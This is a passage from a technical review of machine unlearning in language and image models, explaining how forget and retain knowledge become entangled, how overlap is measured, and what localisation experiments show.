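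Elhage and colleagues themselves write that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks". *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), a survey, describes experiments from 2023 in which the early layers of language models represented many features in superposition, while middle layers included dedicated neurons for some high-level features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that sparse autoencoders have recovered millions of distinct features from shared activation spaces. However, *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites work showing that polysemantic neurons can also arise without a shortage of dimensions, as an incidental result of noise or of training penalties that encourage sparsity. For unlearning, the cause may not matter much, because changing a neuron that serves two subjects can affect both.

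### Knowledge with harmful and harmless uses

Sharing causes the most trouble for dual-use knowledge, which has both harmful and harmless applications. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that unlearning is better suited to deleting particular data than to controlling what a model can do. They say that a piece of knowledge, such as a fact, is typically localised, whereas a capability arises from many pieces working together and is therefore spread more widely through the parameters. Removing the effect of particular training examples is relatively easy, and removing general knowledge learned from many examples is harder. The hardest cases are knowledge whose danger depends on the context and abilities that combine several basic skills.

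In an example from Barez and colleagues, a detailed understanding of software vulnerabilities can help an attacker, but a model also needs it to recognise and avoid similar vulnerabilities in new code. Removing it could leave the model's own safety mechanisms unable to detect them. They add that entanglement makes the side effects of unlearning hard to predict, so developers have to test much more than the subjects they expect to be affected.

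*Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same problem in terms of the weights. Hazardous and benign tasks share vocabulary, grammatical constructions and lines of reasoning, so unrestricted gradient updates change weight matrices that both kinds of task use.

Barez and colleagues also warn that a model may rebuild a removed capability by recombining harmless knowledge that it has kept. This problem is separate from entanglement. A model could store a hazardous procedure and general chemistry in entirely different weights, lose the procedure without any damage to its chemistry, and then work the procedure out again from its remaining knowledge. Less entanglement would reduce the damage to retained knowledge but would not prevent this rebuilding. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) raises the related problem that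 a user can put the removed information back into the prompt and have the model reason about it.

Most of these warnings are arguments about what may happen. Barez and colleagues survey open problems and do not measure how entangled any dual-use subject is. Anyone measuring this would first have to decide where in the model to look.

### Four levels of sharing

Researchers have looked for overlap between subjects in the text, in the model's representations, in its gradients or weights, and in its circuits. Two subjects can overlap at one of these levels but not at another.

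Entanglement is easiest to see in the text. *BLUR* (Hu, Kale and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of overlapping forget and retain questions, points out that some questions belong in both categories. Suppose a developer has removed a model's knowledge of biological weapons, and a user asks whether Botox is an appropriate treatment for migraines. Botox is botulinum toxin, which is both a medicine and a potential weapon, so it's unclear how the model should answer.

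BLUR also creates overlaps artificially. In one kind of test, Hu and colleagues joined a question about Harry Potter, which the models should have forgotten, to a question about another fantasy series. The unlearned models gave much less information about the second series than when they were asked about it alone. In another kind of test, the researchers replaced a wrong option in an algebra question with "Mpro", a keyword from the hazardous-knowledge data. This didn't change the correct answer, but some unlearning methods had fitted the keywords so closely that the models answered such questions wrongly or at random.

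Comparing texts requires no access to the model, but it therefore gives the same result for every model trained on them, even if one model keeps biology and medicine apart and another merges them. Shared words can also be a poor guide to shared subject matter. The altered algebra question has only a word in common with the forget set, while two passages about infection may share hardly any distinctive words.

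Representations are the vectors that a particular model computes from text or images. Zhao and colleagues use the vectors from just before an image classifier's final layer. Wybitul and colleagues use a language model's final-layer vectors, averaged over each block of article text and scaled to length one. Both methods can miss overlap in earlier layers, and averaging over a long passage can hide overlap confined to a few tokens.

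An average over a whole set of examples can also hide harm to a few of them. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) therefore tracks damage to each retained or test example according to how close it is to the forget set. It uses a retrained model as the reference, so a change that retraining would also have caused doesn't count as damage. *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2026) addresses the same problem with a separate evaluation set of retained images that resemble the forgotten ones.

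Gradients come closer to what unlearning does. Let $g_f$ and $g_r$ be the gradients of the training loss on the forget and retain sets. A gradient-ascent step of small size $\eta$ changes the weights by $\eta g_f$, and to a first approximation it changes the retain loss by

$$\Delta \ell_{\text{retain}} \approx \eta\, g_f \cdot g_r.$$

If the dot product is positive, forgetting raises the retain loss. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement*. They first raise the loss on the forget set while protecting the less related retained examples, then use projected gradients to limit the damage to closely related ones without undoing the forgetting.

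The approximation holds only for small steps. In a well-trained model, the average retain gradient is close to zero, so the formula can predict almost no damage from a direction that would do a lot of damage over a larger step.

One can also look for weights or neurons that matter to both the forget set and the retain set. *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning* scores each neuron on the two sets separately, because a neuron that is important to the forget set need not be specific to it. Whether the sets overlap still depends on whether one counts neurons or weights. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (Kodama, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) shows this with very small networks. These two-layer networks learn to detect whether any of several clauses is true, where a clause might require that variables 6, 10, 11 and 15 are all on. Their weights are simple enough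 to read directly, and one neuron may detect more than one clause. If two such clauses have no variables in common, they share the neuron but not its input weights, because each variable has its own input weight.

A circuit is a set of components and connections sufficient to reproduce a model's behaviour on some task. *CLUE* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) extracts one circuit from the forget set and another from the retain set. It translates both into logical formulas and uses a solver to look for a way to break the forget circuit while keeping the retain circuit working. Components that the solver cannot consistently assign to either purpose are "conflict neurons".

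A component shared by the forget and retain circuits does not always cause a conflict. Suppose the retain circuit depends on component A. If the forget circuit requires both A and B, disabling B is enough, and A can be left alone. But if either A or B is enough for the forget circuit, both have to be disabled, and A becomes a conflict. CLUE trains the conflict-free forget components on the forget loss alone and the conflict components on both losses. Chen and colleagues report better forgetting and retention than with earlier localisation methods.

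Circuits depend heavily on the data used to find them. Each of CLUE's retain sets tests one narrow skill, such as judging whether a text is positive or negative, so a component outside the retain circuit may still support other knowledge that should be kept. A component can also be as large as an entire MLP, and separate parts of it might support the knowledge to be forgotten and the knowledge to be kept. And because CLUE finds its circuits before unlearning begins, they can become inaccurate as the weights change.

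### The entanglement score

The best-known measure of entanglement works on representations. Zhao and colleagues introduced it for their experiment on whether more entangled forget sets are harder to unlearn. The original model computes one vector for each example. Let $V_{\mathcal{R}}$ be the variance of the retain set, meaning the average squared distance of its vectors from their own mean, and let $V_{\mathcal{S}}$ be the variance of the forget set. Let $d_{\mathcal{R}}$ and $d_{\mathcal{S}}$ be the distances from the two sets' means to $\mu$, the mean over all the training data. Then

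$$\text{Entanglement score} = \frac{V_{\mathcal{R}} + V_{\mathcal{S}}}{\tfrac12\,(d_{\mathcal{R}}^2 + d_{\mathcal{S}}^2)}.$$

The score is the spread within the two sets divided by a measure of how far apart their means are. A high score means the spread is large relative to the separation.

In an example with one-dimensional representations, the retain set is {0, 2} and the forget set is {4, 6}. The means are 1 and 5, the overall mean is 3, and each set has a variance of 1. The numerator is 1 + 1 = 2 and the denominator is ½(4 + 4) = 4, which gives a score of 0.5. If the forget set is {1, 3} instead, the numerator is still 2, but the means are 1 and 2 and the overall mean is 1.5. The denominator falls to ½(0.25 + 0.25) = 0.25 and the score rises to 8, as it should, because the sets now interleave.

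But the score compares only the means of the two sets, so it doesn't measure other differences between them. For example, if the retain set is {−5, 5} and the forget set is {−1, 1}, both means are 0, so the denominator is zero and the score is infinite, the highest entanglement possible. Yet the sets don't overlap, because the forget points lie in the middle and the retain points lie well outside them.

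In high-dimensional representations, the score can also be high for sets that are easy to separate. Suppose the earlier sets {0, 2} and {4, 6} gain nine dimensions in which they share a mean and each has a variance of 1. The numerator rises from 2 to 20 and the denominator stays at 4, so the score rises from 0.5 to 5, although the original dimension still separates the sets perfectly.

The score also depends on the relative sizes of the sets, because $\mu$ lies closer to the mean of the larger one. When the sets are equal in size, the denominator is a quarter of the squared distance between their means. When the forget set is a fifteenth of the data, as in Zhao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, the denominator is about 0.44 of that squared distance. For the same spread and separation, the score is then about 43% lower than it would be with equal-sized sets, so it is best used to compare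 forget sets of similar size.

### Two distances between sets

Because of such blind spots, researchers often check the score against measures that compare whole distributions. One such measure, maximum mean discrepancy, uses a similarity function that is close to 1 for nearby points and close to 0 for distant ones. It compares the average similarity of points within each set to the average similarity of points from different sets. If both sets come from the same distribution, these averages are about equal and the discrepancy is about zero. The discrepancy rises when points are more similar to their own set than to the other, even if the sets have equal means. With a suitable similarity function, it therefore distinguishes {−5, 5} from {−1, 1}.

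The result depends on the similarity function's range, which is how far apart two points can be and still count as similar. If the range is too short, each point is similar only to itself, and if it is too long, the measure detects little beyond a difference in means. Wybitul and colleagues reduce this problem, perhaps deliberately, by summing the similarity over five ranges.

Zhao and colleagues used maximum mean discrepancy to check their score, and the two measures always ranked the forget sets in the same order. On CIFAR-10, the discrepancy fell from 0.052 to 0.028 as the entanglement score rose from 310 to 1,612. The agreement was much weaker on CIFAR-100, a similar collection of photographs with 100 classes, where the score quadrupled but the discrepancy fell by less than 0.1%, possibly because of a badly chosen range. The check therefore supports the order of the CIFAR-100 forget sets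 but gives almost no evidence of how large the differences between them are.

The Wasserstein distance measures how far the points of one set must move to turn it into the other, when the points are paired to keep the movement as small as possible. In one dimension, this means matching the points in order. For {−5, 5} and {−1, 1}, each point moves by 4, so the mean squared distance is 16. The mean squared distance for {0, 2} and {4, 6} is also 16, although the entanglement score is infinite for the first pair of sets and 0.5 for the second.

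The Wasserstein distance is hard to estimate reliably in many dimensions. The sliced version projects both sets onto many random lines, computes the squared one-dimensional distance on each, and takes the average. Wybitul and colleagues use 512 lines. A difference in only one direction contributes little to this average, because most random lines are nearly perpendicular to it. In 1,024 dimensions, a shift between two otherwise identical sets contributes only about a thousandth of its squared length. The absolute values therefore mean little. Wybitul and colleagues apply all three measures to a suite of models with graded entanglement and report each value relative to that of their ordinarily trained model.

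All three measures compare representations, and none of them shows whether the network uses the same weights for both sets. For example, suppose a network has a single weight $w$ and represents an input $x$ as $wx$. If $w = 1$ and the inputs are {0, 2} for the retain set and {4, 6} for the forget set, the entanglement score is a low 0.5. But every output depends on $w$, so halving it to disturb the forget set also changes the retain outputs, from {0, 2} to {0, 1}. The score is still 0.5 afterwards. Two separate groups of weights can also produce similar vectors for different inputs. The representations can then overlap heavily even though an update to one group would leave the other unchanged.

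## Can knowledge be stored in one place and still be entangled?

Knowledge can be both localised and entangled, as when the few weights that hold a model's knowledge of a virus also support its knowledge of vaccines. It can also be spread across a whole network without interfering with anything else. Wybitul and colleagues therefore treat localisation and entanglement as separate structural properties. The two become linked when someone chooses which weights to update, because that choice also determines which retained knowledge the update can damage.

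A short calculation shows how. It is this reference's own illustration, although its approximations are standard and parts of it appear in earlier work.

### The cost of one small step

Let $g$ be the gradient of the forget loss. Its entry for each weight is the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. A small change $\delta$ to the weights raises the forget loss by about $g \cdot \delta$.

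The retain loss needs a finer approximation, because its gradient is close to zero in a well-trained model. Suppose the weights sit exactly at its minimum, so that the damage comes from the curvature:

$$\Delta \ell_{\text{retain}} \approx \tfrac12\, \delta^{\top} H \delta.$$

The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the retain loss. For a unit vector $u$, $u^{\top}Hu$ measures how sharply the retain loss curves upwards along $u$. A value of zero means that the loss is flat in that direction, so the weights can move a little way along it without raising the loss.

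Localised unlearning adds a mask $M$, a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each weight that may change and a 0 for each frozen weight. A gradient-ascent step of size $\eta$ is then $\delta = \eta Mg$, and it raises the forget loss by $\eta\, g \cdot Mg = \eta |Mg|^2$. To raise the forget loss by a chosen amount $c$, the step size has to be $\eta = c/|Mg|^2$. Putting this into the formula for the damage gives

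$$\text{retain cost} \approx \frac{c^2\,(Mg)^{\top}H(Mg)}{2\,|Mg|^4} = \frac{c^2}{2\,|Mg|^2}\; u^{\top}Hu, \qquad u = \frac{Mg}{|Mg|}.$$

Localisation affects $|Mg|^2$, the part of the squared gradient that the mask lets through. If a fact is localised, $g$ is large for a few weights and close to zero for the rest, so a small mask can capture nearly all of the squared gradient. If the mask captures only a quarter, the chosen weights must move twice as far to produce the same forgetting, which at equal curvature quadruples the damage to retained knowledge.

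The term $u^{\top}Hu$, the curvature of the retain loss along the step, measures entanglement. When it is large, moving in the direction that removes the unwanted knowledge also disturbs the knowledge to be kept. This meaning of entanglement is narrower than Wybitul and colleagues' definition, which also counts shared parameters and pathways.

### Four cases with two weights

Suppose a network has two weights, and the retained knowledge constrains them in only one direction, $v$. The retain loss has curvature 10 along $v$ and is flat at right angles to it, so $H = 10\,vv^{\top}$. If $g$ has length one, both weights change, and the forget loss rises by $c = 0.1$, then the retain loss rises by $0.05\,(g \cdot v)^2$.

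| Knowledge to be forgotten | $g$ | $v$ | Retain cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Localised and separate | $(1,0)$ | $(0,1)$ | 0 |
| Localised and entangled | $(1,0)$ | $(1,0)$ | 0.05 |
| Spread out and separate | $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ | $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ | 0 |
| Spread out and entangled | $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ | $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ | 0.05 |

The increase in retain loss depends only on the angle between $g$ and $v$, not on whether the knowledge is stored in one weight or spread over two. When the knowledge is both localised and entangled, someone could identify the right weight perfectly and still raise the retain loss by the full 0.05, because that loss depends on the same weight.

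The zeros come from assuming that the retain loss is perfectly flat in one direction. If its curvature in that direction were 0.1, those two increases in retain loss would be 0.0005, still a hundred times smaller than the others.

The spread-out, separate case is the least intuitive, because both weights affect both kinds of knowledge. If the weights change by $\Delta w_1$ and $\Delta w_2$, the retain loss rises by $2.5\,(\Delta w_1 - \Delta w_2)^2$, while the forget loss changes in proportion to $\Delta w_1 + \Delta w_2$. Raising both weights by the same amount therefore removes the unwanted knowledge without affecting the retained knowledge.

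### How a mask can create damage

Now suppose that someone unlearns this spread-out, separate knowledge with a mask that lets only the first weight change, perhaps because a localisation method ranked that weight slightly higher. The unrestricted step raised each weight by 0.071, but the masked step has to raise the first weight by 0.141 to achieve the same forgetting. The weights now differ by 0.141, so the retain loss rises by $2.5 \times 0.141^2 = 0.05$, as much as in the entangled cases. The unrestricted step did not raise it at all, because the second weight changed to compensate.

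The same mask doesn't help with the spread-out, entangled knowledge. It halves the curvature along the step, from 10 to 5, but it also keeps only half of the squared gradient. These effects cancel, so the damage to other knowledge stays at 0.05.

A mask does help when the retained knowledge depends mainly on weights outside it. Suppose again that $g = (1,1)/\sqrt2$, but let the retain loss depend on the second weight alone, so that $v = (0,1)$. The unrestricted step raises the retain loss by 0.025, and confining the step to the first weight reduces this increase to zero. In general, for the same increase in forget loss, a mask reduces the damage gradient ascent does to the retain loss only if it reduces the curvature along the step by a larger factor than it reduces the squared gradient. The localisation explanation therefore needs the extra premise that retained knowledge depends little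 on the chosen weights, which a highly concentrated forget gradient does not establish.

One could also improve the direction of the step itself. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Interference-Aware Multi-Task Unlearning* that, for a fixed first-order rise in the forget loss, a step along $H^{-1}g$ raises a quadratic retain loss the least. Multiplying by the inverse of $H$ shortens the step in directions where the retain loss curves sharply and lengthens it in directions where the loss is nearly flat. Plain gradient ascent is optimal only if $g$ is an eigenvector of $H$, meaning that $H$ stretches or shrinks it without turning it. Huang and colleagues expect this to be rare in practice.

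It happens to hold in all four cases in the table, so no mask could have improved on them, but it fails in the example where the mask helped. There the best unrestricted step changes only the first weight, which is what the mask enforces. Any step that a mask allows is also available to an unrestricted update, so a mask can never beat the best unrestricted step. In this calculation, the mask's whole benefit comes from correcting the poor direction of plain ascent. This could still be valuable, because nobody can compute $H^{-1}g$ exactly for a large model.

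### Shared weights and shared directions

Two pieces of knowledge can use the same weights but depend on different directions of change in them, provided the network has more than one weight. Suppose a layer has one output, $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and its input is $(1,-1)$ for retained examples and $(1,1)$ for forget examples. Both kinds of example depend equally on both weights. But because the two inputs are orthogonal, raising each weight by 0.1 changes the output by 0.2 for the forget examples and leaves it unchanged for the retained ones. Orthogonal directions also let a network in superposition keep some features separate even though they use the same neurons.

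Counting the weights that matter to both sets would therefore exaggerate the difficulty here. Scoring each weight separately cannot solve the problem, because such a score can reflect at most the diagonal of $H$. The matrices for the two spread-out cases are

$$H_{\text{separate}} = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & -5 \\ -5 & 5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad H_{\text{entangled}} = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 5 \\ 5 & 5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

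The two matrices have the same diagonal. The diagonal entries alone would predict an increase in loss of 0.025 for both, but the true increases are 0 and 0.05. The sign of the off-diagonal entries determines whether the effects of changing the two weights cancel or reinforce each other.

Some recent methods define the overlap by direction for this reason. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric-disentanglement Unlearning*, collect the gradients of individual retained examples and measure entanglement as the length of the forget gradient's projection onto the space those gradients span. Their method removes this projection before each update, so the rest of the forget gradient has no first-order effect on the loss of any of those examples.

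Using individual gradients matters because averaging them can hide a conflict between examples. Suppose the loss along some direction rises at a rate of 3 for half of the retained examples and falls at a rate of 3 for the other half. A step in that direction immediately harms half of the examples, and as the step gets longer, the harm usually outgrows the benefit to the others. The curvature matrix reflects this conflict even though the average retain gradient along that direction is zero.

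The reported benefits are uneven. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, adding their projection to SimNPO improved forgetting by up to 62% and retention by up to 31%, both measured by extraction strength, which reflects how easily memorised text can be extracted from a model. On hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, accuracy fell by only 0.36%. The larger figures are best cases, so they show that changing the direction can help, but not how much it usually helps.

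*Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning* (2026) also works with directions, namely the singular directions of a weight matrix's gradient, which split the gradient into simple components. Its analysis shows that where the forget and retain gradients conflict strongly along one of these directions, a small update that improves either objective worsens the other. Choosing directions more carefully can't remove such a conflict.

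Huang and colleagues tested both ideas on image networks that perform several tasks with shared weights. Their method confines the update for each task to its own subspace and removes the parts of the forget gradient that align with the retain gradients. On indoor scenes, where they removed chosen images from every task, the unlearning impact score (lower is better) was 22.0%. It rose to 30.8% without the task subspaces, and to 164.4% when they instead stopped protecting other images used for the same tasks. In that experiment at least, avoiding conflicts with closely related retained examples mattered much more than confining the update.

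### Comparison with earlier work on curvature

Unlearning research has used curvature for years. In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2020) wanted to change a network's weights so that no test of the weights could distinguish the network from the retrained model. One of their procedures adds random noise to the weights. They show that this raises the expected retain loss by about $\tfrac12\,\text{tr}(H\Sigma)$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the noise and tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If all the noise lies along one step $\delta$, so that $\Sigma = \delta\delta^{\top}$, this becomes $\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\delta$, the same increase in retain loss as above.

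Golatkar and colleagues also show that, for quadratic losses and a fully trained network, the update $\theta - H^{-1}\nabla \ell_{\text{retain}}$ gives exactly the retrained model. At a minimum of the combined training loss, the forget and retain gradients cancel, so this update moves the weights along $H^{-1}g$, the same direction Huang and colleagues derived by minimising damage.

The cancellation also shows that the calculation is simplified, because it treats the trained model as being at a minimum of the retain loss. The model is actually near a minimum of the combined loss, which is not quite the same place. If $\rho$ is the size of the forget set divided by that of the retain set, the average retain gradient there is $-\rho g$. Raising the forget loss by $c$ therefore lowers the average retain loss by $\rho c$ to first order, because the original weights were a compromise between the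 two sets. With a forget set one-hundredth the size of the retain set and $c = 0.1$, the reduction is 0.001, which is small compared with an increase of 0.05. The reduction is the same for every step that achieves the same forgetting, masked or unmasked, so it doesn't affect which step raises the retain loss less.

This matters more for measures that use only gradients. *How Hard Can It Be?* (2026) measures the hardness of unlearning by the dot product of the forget and retain gradients. At an exact minimum of the combined loss, that product is $-\rho|g|^2$, which depends on the size of the forget gradient and contains no information about overlap. The measure can become informative once unlearning has moved the weights away from that minimum.

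For real networks, Golatkar and colleagues replaced $H$ with the Fisher information matrix, which they calculated from the gradients of individual examples. This matrix was also too large to store, so they kept only its diagonal. They found the diagonal too crude for the full update but good enough for deciding how much noise to add to each weight. One reason may be that a diagonal matrix cannot represent compensating changes like those in the two-weight cases, though other approximation errors may also have contributed.

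There is evidence that a network's weights can move in directions that remove the forget set's influence while barely raising the retain loss. In one experiment, the retain loss stayed almost flat along a straight line from the weights of an original image classifier to those of one retrained without the forget set. The classifiers were small, and both had started from the same pretrained weights, which helps to keep them close together. A plain gradient ascent step on the forget set also need not follow that line.

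The noise method did more damage when the retain set contained images similar to those being forgotten. The error on the retain set was 8.0% after the method removed 100 images from one CIFAR-10 class, but only 2.6% after it removed the whole class, even though the network had forgotten far more. Entanglement is a plausible explanation, because the rest of the class was still in the retain set in the first experiment. The comparison isn't clean, though, because removing a whole class also leaves an easier classification problem, and the results varied widely over only three runs.

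### Limits of the calculation

The formula describes one small step, after which both $g$ and $H$ change, so it can be badly misleading about unlearning, which usually takes many steps. For example, when the model predicts a fact with near certainty, the gradient is close to zero and the formula predicts enormous damage to retained knowledge, but the gradient grows as soon as the model starts to lose the fact. Most methods also train on the retain set during unlearning, which can repair or avoid damage.

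The measure used here averages harm over the retained examples, so it can miss harm to adjacent knowledge. Huang and colleagues show that even exact retraining changes the loss on an individual retained example. The change depends on how that example's gradient relates to the forget gradient through $H^{-1}$.

$H$ is also hard to measure. For a model with 254 million weights, $H$ would have about $6.5 \times 10^{16}$ entries. *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels* (2021) reports computing a second-order update for a network with 3.3 million parameters in under 30 seconds, but *Towards Source-Free Machine Unlearning* (2025) calls storing and inverting a large Hessian impractical. Finding the curvature along a single proposed step takes much less computation, because it requires only the product of $H$ with one vector. Estimates that need the inverse can also be unstable when some directions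 are nearly flat. *Correlation-Guided Fast Machine Unlearning via Hessian Analysis* (2026) therefore adds a small constant to the curvature in every direction, which is called damping. Even so, *Delete and Retain* (2025) cites studies in which curvature-based estimates of the influence of training data proved fragile in deep models.

The calculation also does not measure relearning, because it includes only the immediate changes in the two losses. Golatkar and colleagues used gradient ascent to bring a classifier's error on a forgotten class to 100% with no error on the retain set, yet the classifier relearned the class very quickly.

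## Does unlearning improve when it is confined to the weights that hold the knowledge?

Three studies have tested this, and their main results conflict. Lee and colleagues put knowledge into known weights of a language model and found that unlearning in those weights worked no better than in other weights picked at random. Boglioni and colleagues also chose where to put the knowledge, but found that unlearning in those weights did less damage and often held up better under further training. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) studied facts that models had learned in ordinary training and reported that changing the layers in which a model looks up a fact removes it more durably than changing the components identified by causal tracing.

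The conflict is smaller than it looks, because the studies made different comparisons and did not all measure the same kind of difficulty.

### Localisation methods against random weights

Lee and colleagues first tested existing localisation methods. They used two language models, Llama 3.1 (eight billion parameters) and OLMo 2 (seven billion), and TOFU's 4,000 question-answer pairs about invented authors, with 10% as the forget set. For each method (Activations, MemFlex and WAGLE), they ran NPO on only the 10% of value vectors that the method ranked highest. As a baseline, they ran NPO on the same number of randomly chosen value vectors.

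They unlearned until the model had forgotten nearly everything in the forget set, then blended the unlearned weights with the original ones in 21 proportions. This gave a series of models that had forgotten progressively more, which avoided judging each method at one arbitrary stopping point. For each model, they computed extraction strength, which depends on how much of an answer the model must be given before it can complete the rest word for word. If it needs the first 5 tokens of a 20-token answer, the extraction strength is 1 − 5/20 = 0.75. They then plotted retention against forgetting and used the area under the curve to measure the trade-off across the whole series.

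Their other measure is forget quality when model utility has fallen to 95% of its original value. Forget quality is a p-value, reported here as a logarithm, so a model statistically indistinguishable from a retrained one would score close to 0. Higher is better on both measures.

| Value vectors changed | Llama, area | Llama, forget quality | OLMo, area | OLMo, forget quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
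| Random | 0.529 | −14.87 | 0.582 | −14.13 |
| Activations | 0.522 | −16.84 | 0.542 | −14.44 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | −15.97 | 0.508 | −16.53 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | −16.61 | 0.517 | −15.17 |

Random selection came out ahead in every comparison. Some margins are very small, such as 0.529 against 0.525 for WAGLE on Llama, and Lee and colleagues give no significance tests for this table, so it is safer to say that the localisation methods failed to beat random selection than that they were worse. None of the models came close to matching a retrained one. The original models scored −20.37 and −21.10, and a score of −14 still corresponds to a tiny p-value.

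A localisation method could fail here because it picks the wrong weights, or because picking the right weights does not help. To separate these possibilities, Lee and colleagues needed a model in which they already knew which weights held the knowledge.

### Unlearning in weights known to hold the knowledge

They built one in three steps.

1. They fine-tuned the pretrained model on the retain set, letting every weight change. The result had never seen the forget set, so it also served as the retrained model.
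2. They picked a random 10% of the value vectors and trained the model on the forget set, changing only those vectors. Whatever the model learned about the forget set was therefore in this target region.
3. They ran unlearning twice from the same starting point, once in the target region (the oracle condition) and once in a different random 10% of the value vectors.

They repeated this with five random seeds, both models and four unlearning methods: WGA, NPO, RMU and direct preference optimisation (DPO). NPO derives from DPO, which here trains the model to prefer an "I don't know" answer to the true one. None of the runs used a retain loss.

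| Model and method | Area, random | Area, oracle | p | Forget quality, random | Forget quality, oracle | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, WGA | 0.586 | 0.593 | 0.61 | −10.33 | −10.00 | 0.46 |
| Llama, NPO | 0.625 | 0.619 | 0.71 | −9.45 | −8.56 | 0.31 |
| Llama, DPO | 0.497 | 0.492 | 0.66 | −13.26 | −13.60 | 0.68 |
| Llama, RMU | 0.506 | 0.502 | 0.37 | −13.75 | −13.64 | 0.39 |
| OLMo, WGA | 0.609 | 0.605 | 0.64 | −13.88 | −13.77 | 0.56 |
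| OLMo, NPO | 0.638 | 0.639 | 0.52 | −14.19 | −14.33 | 0.72 |
| OLMo, DPO | 0.561 | 0.568 | 0.36 | −13.62 | −13.52 | 0.57 |
| OLMo, RMU | 0.437 | 0.439 | 0.62 | −12.95 | −13.62 | 0.57 |

The oracle did better than random in 9 of the 16 comparisons and worse in 7, about what chance would give, and every p-value exceeds 0.3. With five seeds, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. But the area measure was sensitive enough to separate the unlearning methods. On Llama, NPO's area was about 0.13 larger than DPO's, whereas the largest gap between oracle and random in any row is 0.007.

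This null result is surprising at first because the oracle condition allowed a perfect solution. Returning every target value vector to its value before step 2 would have restored the retrained model exactly, with complete forgetting and no damage. The unlearning methods were given the right weights to change, but their losses did not specify returning those weights to their earlier values.

The key-value formula helps to explain why the random region did as well. An MLP's output is $\sum_i m_i\mathbf{v}_i$, so the gradient of the forget loss with respect to a value vector is

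$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \mathbf{v}_i} = m_i\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial\,\text{FF}}.$$

The second factor is the same for every value vector in the layer, and $m_i$ depends on how active the hidden unit is, not on whether training has stored anything in $\mathbf{v}_i$. A random tenth of the value vectors should therefore capture about as much of the forget gradient as the tenth that holds the knowledge. The retain loss should also be about equally sensitive to both, since Lee and colleagues picked both at random. Under the small-step formula, updating either region should then do roughly equal damage at the same level of forgetting. They do not make this argument, and it only covers small steps, but it predicts the result they got.

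Suppose, for example, that a layer has two hidden units, both with a memory coefficient of 1 on a question about some author, and that their value vectors are single numbers that start at 0. Training stores the answer by raising $v_1$ to 1, which raises the layer's output from 0 to 1. Unlearning can bring the output back to 0 by returning $v_1$ to 0 or by lowering $v_2$ to −1. Both solutions give the same output on this question, but a rephrased question might activate only the first unit, and then the model with the lowered $v_2$ would still give the answer. If later training raised $v_2$ back to 0, that model would also answer the original question again.

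### Matching the retrained model's activations

Lee and colleagues suspected that the unlearning losses were to blame. Many different settings of the weights can satisfy a loss computed on the model's final output, so such a loss might fail to use the information about where the knowledge is. They repeated the comparison on Llama with a more direct objective, which minimised the squared distance between each layer's MLP outputs and those of the retrained model.

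The random region reproduced the retrained model's MLP outputs about as well as the target region did, and the trade-off curves were similar. Changing other value vectors can evidently compensate for what the target vectors hold, as in the example with two units. One reason may be capacity, since a tenth of the value vectors in a model of this size contains more than a hundred million weights, while the forget set has only 400 question-answer pairs.

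They conclude that effective unlearning does not depend on changing a particular set of parameters. Their evidence supports this for the immediate trade-off, within the limits of the set-up. They considered only value vectors, not keys or attention weights. They also left out retain losses, partly because developers may not have the retain data and partly because training on it weakened forgetting in their runs, although most methods in practice use such data. They did not train the unlearned models further, so the experiment does not show whether the knowledge would return more easily after unlearning in the random region.

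Another factor is that step 1 had already trained the target value vectors on the retain set. Under the localisation explanation, confining unlearning to the weights that store a fact does less damage only if those weights store little else. Lee and colleagues knew which weights stored the forget set, but the same weights also stored facts about other authors that the model should keep.

### Storing people in separate weights

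LACUNA, the testbed of Boglioni and colleagues, separates the two. It consists of two OLMo models, with one billion and seven billion parameters, which the researchers trained further on a mixture of ordinary text and text about 1,200 synthetic people. The text about these people included wiki-style articles, forum posts and reviews that mentioned details such as email addresses and driver's licence numbers, along with templated questions and answers about them.

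The researchers divided the people into six groups and assigned each group a random 5% of the eligible weights, with no overlap. All weights were eligible except those in the input embeddings, the normalisation layers and the last two transformer layers. They assigned weights individually, so each group's share was scattered through the network. They used gradient masking so that training on text about a person changed only the weights of that person's group. Three groups supplied the forget set and the other three the retain set, so 15% of the eligible weights held the personal data to be forgotten and another 15% held the data to be kept.

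Using a smaller share of the weights for each group would have confined the knowledge more narrowly, but neither model memorised the data reliably with 1% or 2% per group. Even with 5%, the models memorised less than when all weights could change. The released test sets therefore include only people whose details the model could reproduce. For each of four kinds of detail (email address, phone number, birth city and driver's licence number), they contain 100 people to forget and 100 to keep.

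The separation is incomplete because the ordinary text in the mixture changed all the weights, including those reserved for personal data. So although the forget weights held none of the retained people's details, they contributed to the model's general use of language.

### Localisation precision

Because the researchers knew the mask, they could measure whether an unlearning method had changed the right weights. They gave each weight a score, such as the size of its change during unlearning, and computed the AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen weight inside the forget mask scores higher than one outside it, counting ties as half. For example, if two weights inside the mask score 3 and 1 and two outside score 2 and 0, the inside weight scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. A method that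 changes weights without regard to the mask gets 0.5.

Boglioni and colleagues also tested signs of precision other than the size of a change. Some scores measured whether unlearning had moved a weight back towards its value before the model was trained on the personal data. Others compared the change with the change the same method made to a model without masked data. Another combined all of these measures in a classifier. For each method, they reported the highest AUC from any applicable score.

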